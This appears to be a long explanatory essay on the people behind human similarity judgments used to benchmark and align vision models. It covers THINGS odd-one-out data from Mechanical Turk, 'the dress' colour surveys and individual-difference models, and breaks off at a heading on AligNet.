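Researchers who compare cultures usually record where their participants live and what language they speak. These details are often harder to establish for the people who supply similarity judgments for AI research. The best-known example is the odd-one-out data for THINGS, a collection of object photographs used in psychology, neuroscience and machine learning. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk made the 4.7 million choices in short batches for small payments.

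### From recruitment to release

Workers did the odd-one-out task in batches of 20 trials, with half a second between trials. Hebart and colleagues told them to focus on the objects but did not tell them what makes an object odd. After each batch, workers received a form for some personal details and could then stop or do another batch.

Each batch paid $0.10. At the median response time of 2.8 seconds, a batch takes about 67 seconds including the pauses, which works out to roughly $5.40 an hour. That is below the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, and time spent on the form or on slow answers would lower it further. Participants in *Words are all you need?* (2022), another study of similarity judgments on Mechanical Turk, earned $9 to $12 an hour. Low pay doesn't make the answers wrong, but payment by the batch rewards speed. Someone who sees two sensible ways to group a cow, a chicken and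 some grass has little reason to weigh them, and will probably choose whichever comes to mind first.

The dataset began with 5,517,400 choices made by 14,025 workers. The researchers had estimated that about 5 million would be enough for the number of dimensions in their model to stop growing, and they collected 10 per cent more because they expected to discard some. They excluded workers as too fast if, in at least five batches, more than a quarter of their responses took under 0.8 seconds and more than half took under 1.1 seconds. They also excluded workers whose responses were too repetitive, which they checked in sets of at least 200 trials, and workers who had given more than three different ages. This left 4,699,160 choices from 12,340 workers.

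The exclusions removed 14.8 per cent of the choices, compared with 8.65 per cent in the early round that Zheng and colleagues reported. Hebart and colleagues set some exclusion rules in advance and updated others to balance data quality against data loss, so the higher rate doesn't show that the later workers were more careless.

These rules seem less likely to remove unusual but sincere answers than the rules in the old Müller-Lyer study, which excluded people for patterns that a very strong illusion could also produce. The photographs appeared in random order, so a worker who always paired things found in the same place would still have clicked on the left, middle and right about equally often, and would have stayed in the data.

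Psychologists disagree about how far to trust Mechanical Turk. A 2022 study accepted only 14 of its 529 participants as valid. Cuskley and Sulik (2024), in *The Burden for High-Quality Online Data Collection Lies With Researchers*, call the study's central claims "radically misleading" and hold researchers, rather than the platform, responsible for data quality.

The THINGS choices can't be mostly random clicking. If 40 people answered a triplet at random, the most common answer would get about 41 per cent of the clicks. In the triplets that Hebart and colleagues repeated across workers, the most common answer got about 68 per cent. The workers evidently had a good deal in common, but people can answer carefully and consistently and still be unlike the population that a model is supposed to represent.

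Hebart and colleagues set aside 125,101 of the choices to estimate noise ceilings and used the rest to build and test their model. They then put the whole dataset online for anyone to download.

### What the personal details leave out

The 12,340 workers included 6,619 women, 4,400 men and 56 people who gave another answer, while 1,065 didn't report their gender. (These figures add up to 12,140, 200 short of the total.) Women made up about 60 per cent of those who reported their gender.

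The workers whose age was recorded were 36.7 years old on average, with a standard deviation of 11.9, so the sample covers a wider range of ages than the student groups in many psychology studies. Another 5,170 workers have no recorded age, probably in most cases because the form didn't ask for it during the first 1.46 million trials. In *How the mind sees the world*, a commentary on the early results, Riesenhuber (2020) says that around 5,000 people completed those trials, which is close to the number of missing ages.

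The form also invited workers to give their ethnicity, but the 2023 description of the participants has no breakdown by ethnicity. Nor does it give their country, first language or place of upbringing, details that mattered in several of the studies described earlier. For example, Beijing students grouped words differently in Chinese and English, and Italians from the south made more thematic matches than Italians from the north.

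The 2023 description of the THINGS judgments doesn't establish that they came from people in the United States, since it mentions no rule that workers had to live there. A related project, *THINGSplus* (Stoinski, Perkuhn and Hebart, 2023), collected names and ratings for the same objects from 9,263 Mechanical Turk workers, all of whom lived in the US. Hebart also led the similarity project and may well have recruited in the same way, but this is only weak evidence about who took part. Mechanical Turk also has many workers in India, according to *Towards an Atlas of Cultural Commonsense for Machine Reasoning* (2020), so a task open to every country could easily have attracted a mixed group.

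If all the workers lived in the US, the human reference comes from one country, and researchers could compare it directly with answers collected elsewhere. If they lived in several countries, the reference mixes answers from those countries in unknown proportions, and a model could match it well without matching the typical answers of any one country.

Even a full list of the workers' countries would not show how much each country contributed, because some workers made many more choices than others. The 12,340 workers supplied an average of about 381 choices each, or 19 batches, but they could take as many batches as they liked. In the THINGSplus project, Stoinski and colleagues report that workers completed between 1 and 2,345 short tasks each, with a mean of 35 and a standard deviation of 74. If participation in the similarity task was similarly uneven, a fairly small number of very active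 workers supplied a large share of the answers. A pooled reference gives every choice equal weight, so someone who completed 200 batches has 200 times as much influence as someone who completed one. A breakdown of the choices by country would therefore be more informative than a breakdown of the workers.

Workers also judged less than half of one per cent of the roughly 1.06 billion triplets that the 1,854 objects can form. Each pair of objects appeared together in about eight choices on average, usually with a different third object each time. If a tenth of the choices came from one country, that would be fewer than one choice per pair, too few for researchers to compare its judgments of particular pairs with everyone else's. Its 470,000 or so choices might still be enough to estimate the broader dimensions its people used.

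### Objects with American names

The choice of objects also narrows the human reference. Hebart, Dickter and colleagues (2019) drew the 1,854 *THINGS* concepts from American English nouns for concrete things that people can picture and name. They started with an existing word database, merged synonyms, and dropped objects that online workers didn't name consistently. They left out "robin", for example, because people kept calling it a "bird".

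An object could therefore enter the collection only if American English had a noun for it and the people naming objects knew it well enough to use it. A cooking pot or musical instrument that millions of people use every day would be missing if most English speakers had no name for it. The level of detail also depends on who does the naming. Birdwatchers would presumably have kept the robin and perhaps a dozen other birds.

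THINGS is still broader than the usual alternatives. Hebart and colleagues point out that ImageNet has many dogs but no category for people, and that MSCOCO, another standard set of photographs, is dominated by 80 categories, including "giraffe" and "toilet". THINGS includes substances such as sand and grass, as well as faces and body parts. But the researchers list its reliance on American English as a limitation, because it may affect how many objects of each kind the collection contains.

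Those proportions matter because measured similarity depends on the whole set of objects. If a collection has a hundred desserts, the third object shown with a cake and a loaf of bread will often be another dessert, and people will often pick the bread as the odd one out. The cake and the bread would then seem less alike than in a collection with few foods, even if the same people judged both collections.

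Pictures that work well in one country may also work less well in another. In *A cross-culturally standardized set of pictures for younger and older adults* (2004), Carolyn Yoon and colleagues compared how younger and older adults in the United States and China named 260 line drawings of everyday objects. Psychologists had used the set since 1980. Only 57 drawings (22 per cent) produced equivalent levels of agreement in all four groups on both the exact name and the concept. (Two people who say "couch" and "sofa" disagree on the name but agree on the concept.) Another 29 produced equivalent levels of agreement on the concept alone.

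The test was strict, since a drawing had to work equally well across ages as well as countries, and younger and older Americans also differed from each other. People in China therefore did not necessarily fail to recognise the other 174 drawings. But a researcher who assumed that every picture in the full set had the same meaning in China would often be wrong.

Participants in the odd-one-out task don't have to name anything, so differences in vocabulary should matter less, but it still matters whether they recognize the objects. Someone who has never seen a waffle iron may mistake it for a small suitcase and pair it with luggage, and the dataset would record that choice as a judgment about waffle irons.

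The similarity task also used only one photograph for each concept, although the full collection has at least 12. A photograph of a house shows a particular house, so researchers who treat the results as judgments about houses in general assume that another example would have produced much the same answers. Contier, Baker and Hebart (2024), in *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system*, acknowledge that judgments of single photographs may not capture the variety in the rest of the collection. They trained a neural network to estimate scores for the 8,740 photographs in their brain-scanning data. Those scores are useful for research on the brain, but they are predictions, and workers had judged at most one photograph of each object.

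### The 66 dimensions

Researchers often use a summary of the choices instead of the choices. It scores each object on 66 dimensions, each representing how strongly the object has a particular property. Hebart and colleagues found these dimensions with the method that had earlier produced 49 from the smaller dataset. This time they started with 90 random dimensions, fitted them, and removed every one on which no object scored at least 0.1.

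Since the result depends slightly on the random starting numbers, they repeated the process 72 times and kept the version whose dimensions reappeared most reliably in the others. Many of the original 49 dimensions returned in similar form. Some split, such as "plant-related" and "green", and others became more specific, such as "dessert" instead of "food". Hebart inspected and labelled all 66 himself. He had also labelled the original 49, and participants' labels for those mostly agreed with his.

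The dimensions capture very different kinds of similarity. Contier and colleagues describe some that concern kinds of thing, such as "animal-related" and "food-related", and others that concern appearance, such as "repetitive/spiky". The label "tool-related/handheld/elongated" combines use and shape. Contier and colleagues connect the dimensions for houses and furnishings, transport and the outdoors with the scenes behind the objects. The workers therefore didn't group things only by category, although Americans in some of the triad studies tended to group by category.

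One set of dimensions predicts these workers' pooled answers to these photographs fairly well. With 66 dimensions, the model predicted 64.1 per cent of choices not used to train it, a few points below the noise ceiling. This supports a narrower claim than the one in Riesenhuber's commentary, which presents the early results as showing that "people share a mental representation of objects". A dimension can emerge only if the objects differ on it and enough workers use it. In *Core dimensions of human material perception*, for example, 1.8 million similar choices about 600 photographs of materials produced 36 dimensions, many of which concern texture and how surfaces reflect light.

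Pooling can hide a minority's judgments. Suppose a grasshopper scores 0.1 on the food dimension for most workers, a sandwich scores 2.0, and the two have nothing else in common. Their similarity is then 0.1 × 2.0 = 0.2. If the third object is a hammer that resembles neither, the choice rule described earlier predicts that these workers will pair the grasshopper with the sandwich 38 per cent of the time. For workers who regularly eat grasshoppers, the grasshopper's food score might be 1.0, which raises the similarity to 2.0 and the predicted rate to 79 per cent.

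If a tenth of the choices come from the second group, the pooled figure is 42 per cent. To reproduce it, the algorithm would give the grasshopper a food score of about 0.19, which is slightly too high for the majority and far too low for the minority. The finished dimensions would not show that two groups had disagreed. The real model has a dimension labelled "bug-related/non-mammalian/disgusting". People who eat insects might well see something as bug-related without finding it disgusting.

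Some evidence suggests that the dimensions aren't merely a product of the online workers' habits. Contier and colleagues used them to predict brain activity in three people as they viewed thousands of the photographs in a scanner. The dimensions predicted activity across much of the visual system in all three, and the team found a similar pattern in a separate set of brain recordings. The workers' choices therefore probably reflect properties that other people's brains also respond to. But a person's brain can respond to a property without the person using it to decide what belongs together, and we can't learn much about variation between cultures from three people scanned at a US government research centre in Maryland.

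A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Riesenhuber notes that the task is simple and needs no words, which makes it suitable for populations whose concepts may differ. Researchers would need to translate only a short instruction, though they would have to decide whether to keep the American list of objects. Keeping it would make the answers easy to compare but leave out objects that only the new population knows well.

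### Other judgments used with vision models

Several other datasets supply human references for vision models. Researchers use two large ones, BAPPS (2018) and NIGHTS (2023), to train and test measures of how alike two images look. Levels, a newer dataset by Muttenthaler and colleagues, uses the odd-one-out task to test whether models match people on both broad and fine distinctions. Smaller sets often come from laboratories. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* compares networks with judgments from 16 volunteers. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2026) collected judgments of scenes and of sentences describing them.

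| Data | Who judged | What they judged |
|---|---|---|
| THINGS, Hebart and colleagues | 12,340 Mechanical Turk workers; country not reported in the 2023 description | Which of three object photographs is the odd one out |
| BAPPS | Mechanical Turk workers | Which of two distorted image patches is closer to the original |
| NIGHTS | Mechanical Turk workers | Which of two computer-generated images is more like a third |
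| Levels | 473 people | Which of three photographs is the odd one out |
| *Words are all you need?* | 1,492 Mechanical Turk workers, all in the US | Similarity, with verbal descriptions for comparison |
| Kim and colleagues | 628 students in Sydney, Australia | Which of three objects is the odd one out by appearance, by concept and use, or by place |
| *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Outperform Feature-Based But Not Categorical Models* | 16 volunteers at Maastricht University, the Netherlands | Similarity of 92 object pictures without backgrounds |
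| Simkova and colleagues | 63 people | Similarity of 100 scenes and, separately, of 100 captions |

How much the judges' background matters probably depends on the task. In BAPPS, people decide which of two distorted patches, such as a blurred one and a noisy one, looks closer to the original. They don't have to decide what kind of thing the patch shows, so habits of grouping by category or relationship are unlikely to affect the answer. Those habits could affect answers much more in THINGS and Levels. A designer who can afford to recruit in only one more country would learn more by repeating an odd-one-out task there than by repeating BAPPS.

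Screening can narrow a sample further, even when the participants' country is known. Workers in *Words are all you need?* had to have completed more than 5,000 tasks with a 99 per cent approval rate. This is a sensible way to find careful people, but it also selects for people who do a lot of online piecework and usually give answers that employers accept.

NIGHTS also filtered its items, keeping only the roughly 20,000 comparisons on which all the judges agreed. This gives engineers a clear target, since a model that gets an answer wrong disagrees with everyone asked. But it also removes most of the evidence that people differ, and judges from somewhere else might have agreed on a different set.

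## How much individuals within one population differ

Even people who share a country and a language can disagree about a single picture. In February 2015, a photograph of a striped dress spread across the internet because some people saw it as blue and black and others as white and gold, often while looking at the same screen. Cecilia Bleasdale had taken it in an English shop in the fading light of a winter afternoon. The dress is blue and black, but the photograph is overexposed, and its pixels look blue and brown when seen on their own.

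### The dress

In *Striking individual differences in color perception uncovered by ‘the dress’ photograph*, Lafer-Sousa, Hermann and Conway (2015) asked 1,401 people, most of them on Mechanical Turk, to fill in the two colours in a sentence about the dress. Fifty-seven per cent answered blue and black, 30 per cent white and gold, and 11 per cent blue and brown.

People described the dress in their own words, so a question with only two options can't have created the split. They also chose matching colours for parts of the dress from a full range, and their choices formed three clusters, one for each main description. So the people who said "white" were not just using the word more loosely than others. A fuller analysis, *#TheDress* (Lafer-Sousa and Conway, 2017), describes blue and brown as a transition state between the two main ways of seeing the picture.

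Other surveys got quite different proportions. The largest, *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation* (2017), collected 13,417 responses in two runs. *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests* had 52 observers. *Exploring the Determinants of Color Perception Using #Thedress and Its Variants* describes a demonstration with the real dress, lit by a bluish and a yellowish lamp at once.

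| Survey | People | Blue and black | White and gold | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lafer-Sousa and colleagues | 1,401 | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| *Illumination assumptions account for individual differences in the perceptual interpretation*, 2015 run | 8,084 | 27% | 59% | 14% |
| The same survey, 2016 run | 5,333 | 31% | 56% | 13% |
| *Assessment of #TheDress With Traditional Color Vision Tests* | 52 | 29% | 40% | 31% |
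| Real dress under two lamps | 847 | 46% | 12% | 42% |

Differences in method probably explain some of this. People in the largest survey chose from a list and reported what they had seen the first time, and many had followed a link from a popular science article. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues showed the picture at 36 per cent of its original size. In a follow-up, more people saw white and gold when the picture was larger, and fewer did when it was blurred. So we can't say that a fixed share of the population sees the dress as white and gold, though respondents didn't come close to agreeing in any of the surveys.

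The usual explanation is that people make different assumptions about the lighting. The light that reaches the eye depends on both the surface and the light falling on it, so the visual system has to allow for the lighting to work out the surface's colour. In an example with invented numbers, a pale stripe sends 0.48 units of red light and 0.64 of blue to the eye. If the lighting is bluish, with 0.6 units of red and 0.8 of blue, the fabric must reflect 80 per cent of each, so it is white. If the lighting is yellowish, with 1.2 units of red and 0.8 of blue, the fabric must reflect 40 per cent of the red and 80 per cent of the blue, so it is blue.

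In most photographs, the lighting is clear enough for everyone to allow for it in about the same way. In the photograph of the dress, the upper part suggests daylight and the lower part suggests a lamp. Witzel, Racey and O'Regan (2017), in *The most reasonable explanation of "the dress"*, add that people are surprised to disagree about the colours because they don't realise how much their answer depends on an assumption about the lighting.

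The best evidence for this account comes from changing the lighting. When Lafer-Sousa and colleagues placed the dress in scenes with obviously bluish or yellowish light, most people saw the colours the account predicts. In the large online survey, people who thought the dress was in shadow, where light tends to be bluish, were 20 to 40 percentage points more likely to report white and gold. This is weaker evidence, because someone who sees a white dress might conclude afterwards that it must be in shadow. Toscani, Gegenfurtner and Doerschner (2017), in *Differences in illumination estimation in #thedress*, asked people to estimate the lighting itself and also concluded that people differ in the colour of light they assume in the foreground.

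It is less clear why people make different assumptions. One suggestion is that early risers have seen more daylight and late risers more lamplight. In both runs of the large survey, early risers were more likely to see white and gold. The study of 52 observers found no such link, though it could easily have missed one. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues found that women and older people were more likely to see white and gold, but the effects were modest, with each extra year of age raising the odds by about 2 per cent.

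In the same study, the 160 participants from India did not differ reliably from the 1,147 from the United States in how often they chose white and gold over blue and black, although they were less likely to give either of these answers. A researcher who knew only that someone was American could not have guessed with much confidence what that person saw.

Individual differences in how people see the dress are fairly stable but not permanent. Lafer-Sousa and colleagues retested 28 people after three to five days, and 25 saw the same colours as before. But 45 per cent of those who knew the picture before the study said the dress had changed colour for them at some point.

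A pooled reference would work badly for this picture. If it used the most common answer, the "human" colours would be blue and black in one survey and white and gold in another. If it averaged the colours people chose as matches, the result would fall between the two main groups, perhaps close to the blue and brown that only about one person in nine reported.

### Whether some people are generally prone to illusions

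Most evidence suggests that people do not differ mainly in how easily illusions in general fool them. A researcher therefore probably couldn't measure each person once and predict how they would see other figures.

In *Is there a neural common factor for visual illusions?*, Jastrzębowska, Ozkirli and colleagues (2026) tested 30 people on 13 illusions, including the Müller-Lyer and Ebbinghaus figures. Participants used a mouse to adjust one part of each figure until it seemed to match another, for example in length or size. They made each adjustment twice, and the two settings agreed well for every illusion except one involving shades of grey.

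Even so, people's susceptibility to one illusion usually correlated only weakly with their susceptibility to another. The strong correlations were mostly between two versions of the same illusion, such as two Ebbinghaus figures with different surrounding circles. The only other strong one was between two illusions in which small shapes vanish from the edge of vision. Imprecise measurement can't explain most of the weak correlations, because nearly all of them were well below the highest values that measurements of that precision could have produced.

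With only 30 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.36 to be significant, and the threshold is higher after correcting for the 78 pairs of illusions that the researchers compared. The study therefore can't rule out a slight general tendency, but other studies also found little evidence of one. Grzeczkowski and colleagues found mostly weak correlations in 2017. *Influences of orientation on the Ponzo, contrast, and Craik-O’Brien-Cornsweet illusions* reports slightly negative correlations between three illusions, and the results were seven to nine times more likely if there was no positive correlation than if there was one. *Consistently Inconsistent Perceptual Illusions in Nonhuman Primates* describes an older study of 490 people and 26 illusions, in which people with better spatial ability were more susceptible to some illusions and less susceptible to others.

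Some researchers had proposed that susceptibility to different illusions has a common cause in the brain. They reported that people with a larger primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, were less susceptible to several illusions. Jastrzębowska and colleagues could not reproduce those results.

We can therefore learn how a person responds to the Müller-Lyer figure only by showing them that figure or one very like it. Na and colleagues found a similar pattern in analytic and holistic thinking, where a person's score on one task did not predict their score on another. A single score for how "illusion-prone" a judge is would be of little use to someone building a human reference.

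### Agreement with oneself and with other people

In the earlier example of a knife, a table and a candelabra, asking the same people again could show whether they had steady preferences or wavered, which one set of answers couldn't. The three possible pairs got 55, 33 and 12 per cent of the answers, so two randomly chosen people would agree 43 per cent of the time (0.55² + 0.33² + 0.12²). A person asked again would also repeat their own answer 43 per cent of the time if everyone wavers in the same way, but every time if everyone has a fixed preference.

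For THINGS, Hebart and colleagues collected about 37,000 trials to measure how consistent individuals are. These are the main figures:

| Comparison | Score |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 33.3% |
| The 66-dimension model's predictions | 64.13% |
| Noise ceiling between people, two sets of triplets | 67.67% and 68.74% |
| The same person answering again | 86.34% |

The gap between roughly 68 and 86 per cent suggests that much of the disagreement is personal, and it may understate the difference. The between-person ceiling of 68 per cent measures how often people give the most common answer, not how often two people agree with each other. If the most common answer got 68 per cent for every triplet and the other two got 16 per cent each, two random people would agree only 51 per cent of the time. If the shares vary between triplets, that figure could be anywhere from 51 to 68 per cent. The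 86 per cent should be compared with this range if it is simply how often a person's second answer matched their first.

However, the 86 per cent is probably too high, because the repeats came only 16 to 20 triplets, or about a minute, apart, and people may have remembered their answers. If they gave a remembered answer in a quarter of the repeats and judged afresh in the rest, their real consistency would be about 82 per cent. Memory could explain the whole gap only if people repeated a remembered answer in at least 57 per cent of cases, which seems high but not impossible for photographs seen a minute earlier.

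Besides memory, a temporary strategy could make someone's answers consistent within a session. They might choose by colour for a few minutes and by use the next day, so the consistency wouldn't reflect a lasting difference from other people. Researchers could check for this by repeating the triplets after several days, as Lafer-Sousa and colleagues did with the dress.

The THINGS model, at 64 per cent, is about four points below the between-person ceiling but 22 points below the same-person figure. A better description of the typical worker could therefore add only a few points. Most of any further gain would have to come from knowing who was answering, which is why Hebart and colleagues suggest building models of individual participants.

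Brain recordings give some evidence that personal differences last longer than a minute. In *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014) scanned people on two days as they looked at unfamiliar objects and personally meaningful ones. They then compared the patterns of brain activity to find which objects produced similar patterns in each person. Each person had a distinctive arrangement of similarities that stayed stable across the two days. In a high-level visual area, this arrangement also predicted what was unusual about the person's similarity judgments, but only for personally meaningful objects. Pictures of unfamiliar objects may therefore reveal less of a person's individuality than pictures of their own belongings.

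Experience can also affect how well people recognise things. In *Enhanced and idiosyncratic neural representations of personally typical scenes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), participants drew what they considered a typical kitchen, bedroom, office and three other kinds of room. The researchers turned the drawings into computer-generated pictures in one style, so that drawing skill would not matter, and showed them briefly. People identified the kind of room more accurately from pictures based on their own drawings than from those based on someone else's. Copying photographs beforehand did not give the same advantage, so having just drawn a scene is unlikely to explain the result.

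Participants' brain signals also distinguished the kinds of room better when the pictures came from their own drawings, starting about 175 milliseconds after a picture appeared. The last two layers of a neural network trained to classify scenes predicted the signals less well for these pictures than for pictures based on other people's drawings. Wang and colleagues think people compare rooms with personal prototypes, which a network trained on one collection of photographs doesn't have. If so, a single network can match what people's brains have in common and still miss part of how each person recognises a kitchen.

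### Giving each person their own weights

Individual weights offer a simple way to model such differences. In INDSCAL, one of the methods from the 1970s, each object has a position on dimensions that everyone shares, and each person has a weight for each dimension. For person k, the squared distance between objects i and j is:

d²_ijk = sum over r of w_kr (x_ir − x_jr)²

Here x_ir is the position of object i on dimension r, and w_kr is the weight that person k gives to that dimension. A larger weight makes differences on the dimension count for more, and a weight of zero removes the dimension. Two people can therefore use the same map of objects but disagree about which objects are close together.

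Suppose there are two dimensions, colour and shape, and three pairs of objects. Pair A differs only in colour, with a squared difference of 1. Pair B differs only in shape, also with a squared difference of 1. Pair C differs in both, with a squared difference of 0.6 in each. Anna judges only by colour, so her weights are (1, 0), and Ben judges only by shape, so his are (0, 1).

| Pair | Squared differences in colour and shape | Anna's distance | Ben's distance | Average |
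|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.5 |
| B | (0, 1) | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| C | (0.6, 0.6) | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Anna and Ben both rank pair C second, and it is the only pair on which they agree exactly. (The table gives squared distances, but taking square roots wouldn't change either person's ranking.) In the average, pair C is the farthest apart, and A and B are tied. The average describes someone who gives colour and shape equal weight, which neither Anna nor Ben does. A model trained on these averages would be wrong about pair C for both of them.

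A majority vote doesn't always avoid this problem. Suppose three people each answer three triads like the cow, the chicken and the grass. Each person matches by kind in two triads and by relationship in the other, but the triad matched by relationship is different for each person. The majority matches by kind in all three triads, although nobody answered that way. A model trained on the majority answers would match by kind more consistently than any of the three people.

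Researchers have begun to apply individual weights to the odd-one-out task. *Modeling individual mental representations underlying similarity judgments* describes a method that finds a shared set of features and weights them differently for each person. The researchers tried it on accents and found that people's first language can shape how they hear accents. The weights in such a model would represent a listener's background, so it would not need a separate map of accents for each language group.

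*Modeling, Measuring, and Mapping Individual Differences in Mental Object Representations* used photographs of everyday objects to study 779 participants in the United States. Allowing for individual differences improved predictions of people's choices. In 199 English-speaking participants, the researchers also measured these differences reliably and related them to age and gender. This is more direct evidence of lasting differences between people within one country than the gap in THINGS, because the researchers modelled individuals instead of inferring differences from two overall percentages. But a reliable link with age or gender can still be weak, so these results don't show that most people of the same age and gender judge alike.

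McKnight (2022), in *Age-Related Differences in Object-Similarity Judgment*, used THINGS answers to compare people aged 25 to 35 with people aged 50 to 60. McKnight kept the 49 dimensions from the early round and estimated how much weight each age group gave to each dimension, such as whether objects were metallic or related to food. Because the weights are for groups rather than individuals, they show how typical answers differ between the groups but not how widely people vary within each one. McKnight also gave selected triplets to six-year-olds and found weak support for the older view that children move from thematic towards taxonomic matching as they grow up.

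### Subgroups or a continuous spread

Individual weights can vary gradually across a population, or people can fall into a few distinct groups. Distinct groups could each have their own human reference, but a gradual spread has no natural dividing point.

In *Finding motifs in mental representations of faces, places, and objects* (2025), Colón and Rogers argued that people fall into groups. They recruited separate online samples of 41 people for faces, 39 for places and 47 for objects. In each of about 600 trials, participants saw one picture above two others and chose which of the two was more like it. The pictures were computer-generated and varied in five controlled ways, which for faces were age, race, gender, setting and time of day. With so many answers from each person, the researchers could build a separate map for every participant and then group people whose maps were similar.

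They found three groups for faces and two each for places and objects. To see what each group relied on, they tested how well its map predicted a picture's properties, where guessing would be right half the time. One group's map predicted race, gender and age almost perfectly, but setting and time of day hardly better than chance. Another group's map predicted race, setting (91 per cent of the time) and time of day (82 per cent), but not age or gender. People in this second group seem to have paid attention to the background of a portrait, which most researchers would probably not consider part of the face.

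A person's own map predicted their remaining answers best. For faces and objects, maps from members of the same group also predicted those answers better than maps from people outside the group, but for places they did not. The two place groups may therefore be unrelated to how people choose.

Better prediction within a group doesn't show that the groups are distinct. If people vary gradually and researchers split the range in half, people in the same half will still be more alike on average than people in different halves. The method also has to divide people into at least two groups before scoring the fit, so it can't easily show that there is only one. With around 40 people in each sample, Colón and Rogers have good evidence that the differences are systematic, but not that people fall into a small number of distinct groups.

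### Differences in emphasis and reversed preferences

*The shape of individual differences in judgment* (Higashi, 2026) reanalysed ten public datasets in which about 20,000 people rated faces, artworks, photographs and jokes, to find out what form the differences between raters take. It also analysed two other datasets, one of smells and one in which 129 students rated art, fashion and landscapes. INDSCAL needs many judgments from each person, but Higashi trained a network to estimate a short description of a person from only 10 to 20. A second network used that description to predict the person's other answers.

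Higashi compared four versions of the model, each allowing more freedom than the last. The simplest treats everyone alike. The second lets people give each shared dimension more or less weight, but everyone must value the same end more. The third also lets people differ on which end they value more, and the fourth adds personal reactions to particular items. If a version with more freedom doesn't predict new people any better, the extra freedom is probably not needed. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual judgments for three of the datasets. The tasks differ, so only numbers within the same row are comparable.

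| Judgments | Everyone alike | Different emphasis | Reversals allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging faces by apparent personality, 1,682 people | 0.299 | 0.338 | 0.341 |
| Rating artworks, main sample of about 550 people | 0.432 | 0.554 | 0.575 |
| Rating artworks, 129 students in Japan and China | 0.473 | 0.501 | 0.508 |

For faces, differences in emphasis were enough. Allowing reversals barely helped in most face datasets, although in two it gave a small advantage, which Higashi can't explain. A separate check used raters' own weights, without the networks. In a dataset where 60 people each rated the attractiveness of 5,500 faces, nobody's weights pointed against those of the population overall.

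The gain from emphasis looks small, but it also appeared in an odd-one-out task with faces, where accuracy rose from 58.8 to 65.0 per cent after 20 triplets from a new person. When people judged which faces were alike, Higashi also predicted a person's choices more accurately from that person's own earlier answers than from the most common answer among about 23 other raters. A between-person noise ceiling therefore limits only models that give everyone the same answer.

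When rating artworks, people differed most in how much they preferred figurative to abstract art. The population as a whole leaned towards figurative works, but 28 per cent of raters in the main sample leaned towards abstract ones. Raters' scores had a single peak, so this minority did not form a separate group. The peak was about 0.62 standard deviations from the point where the preference reverses, and a bell curve centred there would put about 27 per cent of people on the abstract side. Photographs showed a similar but weaker spread. These results strengthen the doubt about distinct subgroups, though Higashi didn't analyse the data that Colón and Rogers collected.

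The artwork result concerns taste rather than similarity, because raters said how much they liked each work. Someone who loves abstract paintings and someone who hates them could agree completely about which paintings are abstract and which are alike. In the INDSCAL formula, a reversed preference would be a negative weight. A negative weight on colour would make two objects count as more alike the more they differed in colour, which makes little sense for similarity. The finding therefore gives no reason to expect that some people reverse the dimensions behind odd-one-out answers. It matters more for models that score how attractive or well made a picture is, since an average rating would get the direction of preference wrong for more than a quarter of the main sample.

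Even for taste, the share depends on who does the rating. The 129 students in Japan and China rated 2,345 of the same artworks and differed from one another much less than people in the main sample did. Overall, 3.1 per cent of the students had weights that pointed against their population's, compared with 9.6 per cent of the main sample. The two samples also differed in age, recruitment and rating scale, so Higashi doesn't attribute the gap to culture. Students who went against the majority on art were no more likely than other students to do so on fashion or landscapes.

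Higashi also tested whether the descriptions of individuals revealed their personal characteristics. For artworks, the descriptions accounted for over 80 per cent of the variation in people's preference for abstract art, but did not encode their age, sex or stated interest in art. For faces, the descriptions predicted whether someone preferred male or female faces. But when used to sort raters into four groups by sex and sexual orientation, they were right only 33 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Race, region of ancestry, sex and age were also hard to recover in the datasets on face similarity and apparent personality.

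This result is compatible with the study of 779 Americans, which linked object judgments to age and gender. Age and gender may have a measurable effect on which objects seem alike but account for little of the total variation between people. Faces and artworks may also differ from everyday objects in this respect. Higashi's work is also a reanalysis without a preregistered plan, and its main hypotheses were formed after the first dataset had been examined. Still, a designer who recruits equal numbers of men and women across a range of ages shouldn't assume that the panel covers the main differences in how people judge.

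## How alignment training spreads one group's judgments through a model

Engineers can use answers about fewer than two thousand photographs to change how a network represents every picture it processes. If the people who gave the answers share a habit, such as matching things by kind, the network may reproduce that habit on pictures none of them saw. Researchers have demonstrated most of the steps by which this could happen, but the main studies of alignment training did not trace a group-specific bias from the judges to a finished model.

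### Fitting a linear transform

The basic method dates from 2022. Muttenthaler and colleagues left the network itself unchanged and multiplied each picture's vector x by a matrix W, a square table of numbers that rescales and mixes the features. The similarity of pictures i and j then becomes the dot product of Wx_i and Wx_j. The researchers put these similarities into the choice rule for odd-one-out trials and looked for the W with the lowest loss:

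loss = −(1/n) × (sum over n answers of log P(chosen pair)) + λ × (sum of the squared entries of W)

The first part is small when the transformed vectors give high probabilities to the pairs that people chose. The second part penalizes large entries in W, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose a network has two features, "animal" and "pasture", and represents a cow as (1, 1), a chicken as (1, 0) and grass as (0, 1). The cow is equally similar to the chicken and the grass, so the choice rule gives each of these two pairings a probability of 42 per cent. If most people pair the cow with the chicken, fitting W might multiply the animal feature by 1.5 and the pasture feature by 0.5. The probability of pairing the cow with the chicken then rises to 81 per cent, and that of pairing it with the grass falls to 11 per cent. Each answer that pairs the cow with the chicken now adds 0.22 to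 the sum instead of 0.86. If most people had paired the cow with the grass, fitting would have raised the pasture multiplier and lowered the animal one.

W acts on features, so it also changes the similarities between pictures that nobody judged. If a sheep, an owl and a fence have the same feature values as the cow, the chicken and the grass, they get the same new probabilities.

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested whether the transforms generalised by using photographs they had left out of the fitting. On these photographs, the networks trained on captioned images or on a very large private photo collection matched 60 to 61.5 per cent of human choices, against a ceiling of about 67 per cent. The transforms also improved the match with two other datasets, each built from 20 people's arrangements of pictures on a screen by similarity. The transforms had therefore captured something more general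 than the answers to particular triplets.

### AligNet's teacher and its synthetic judgments

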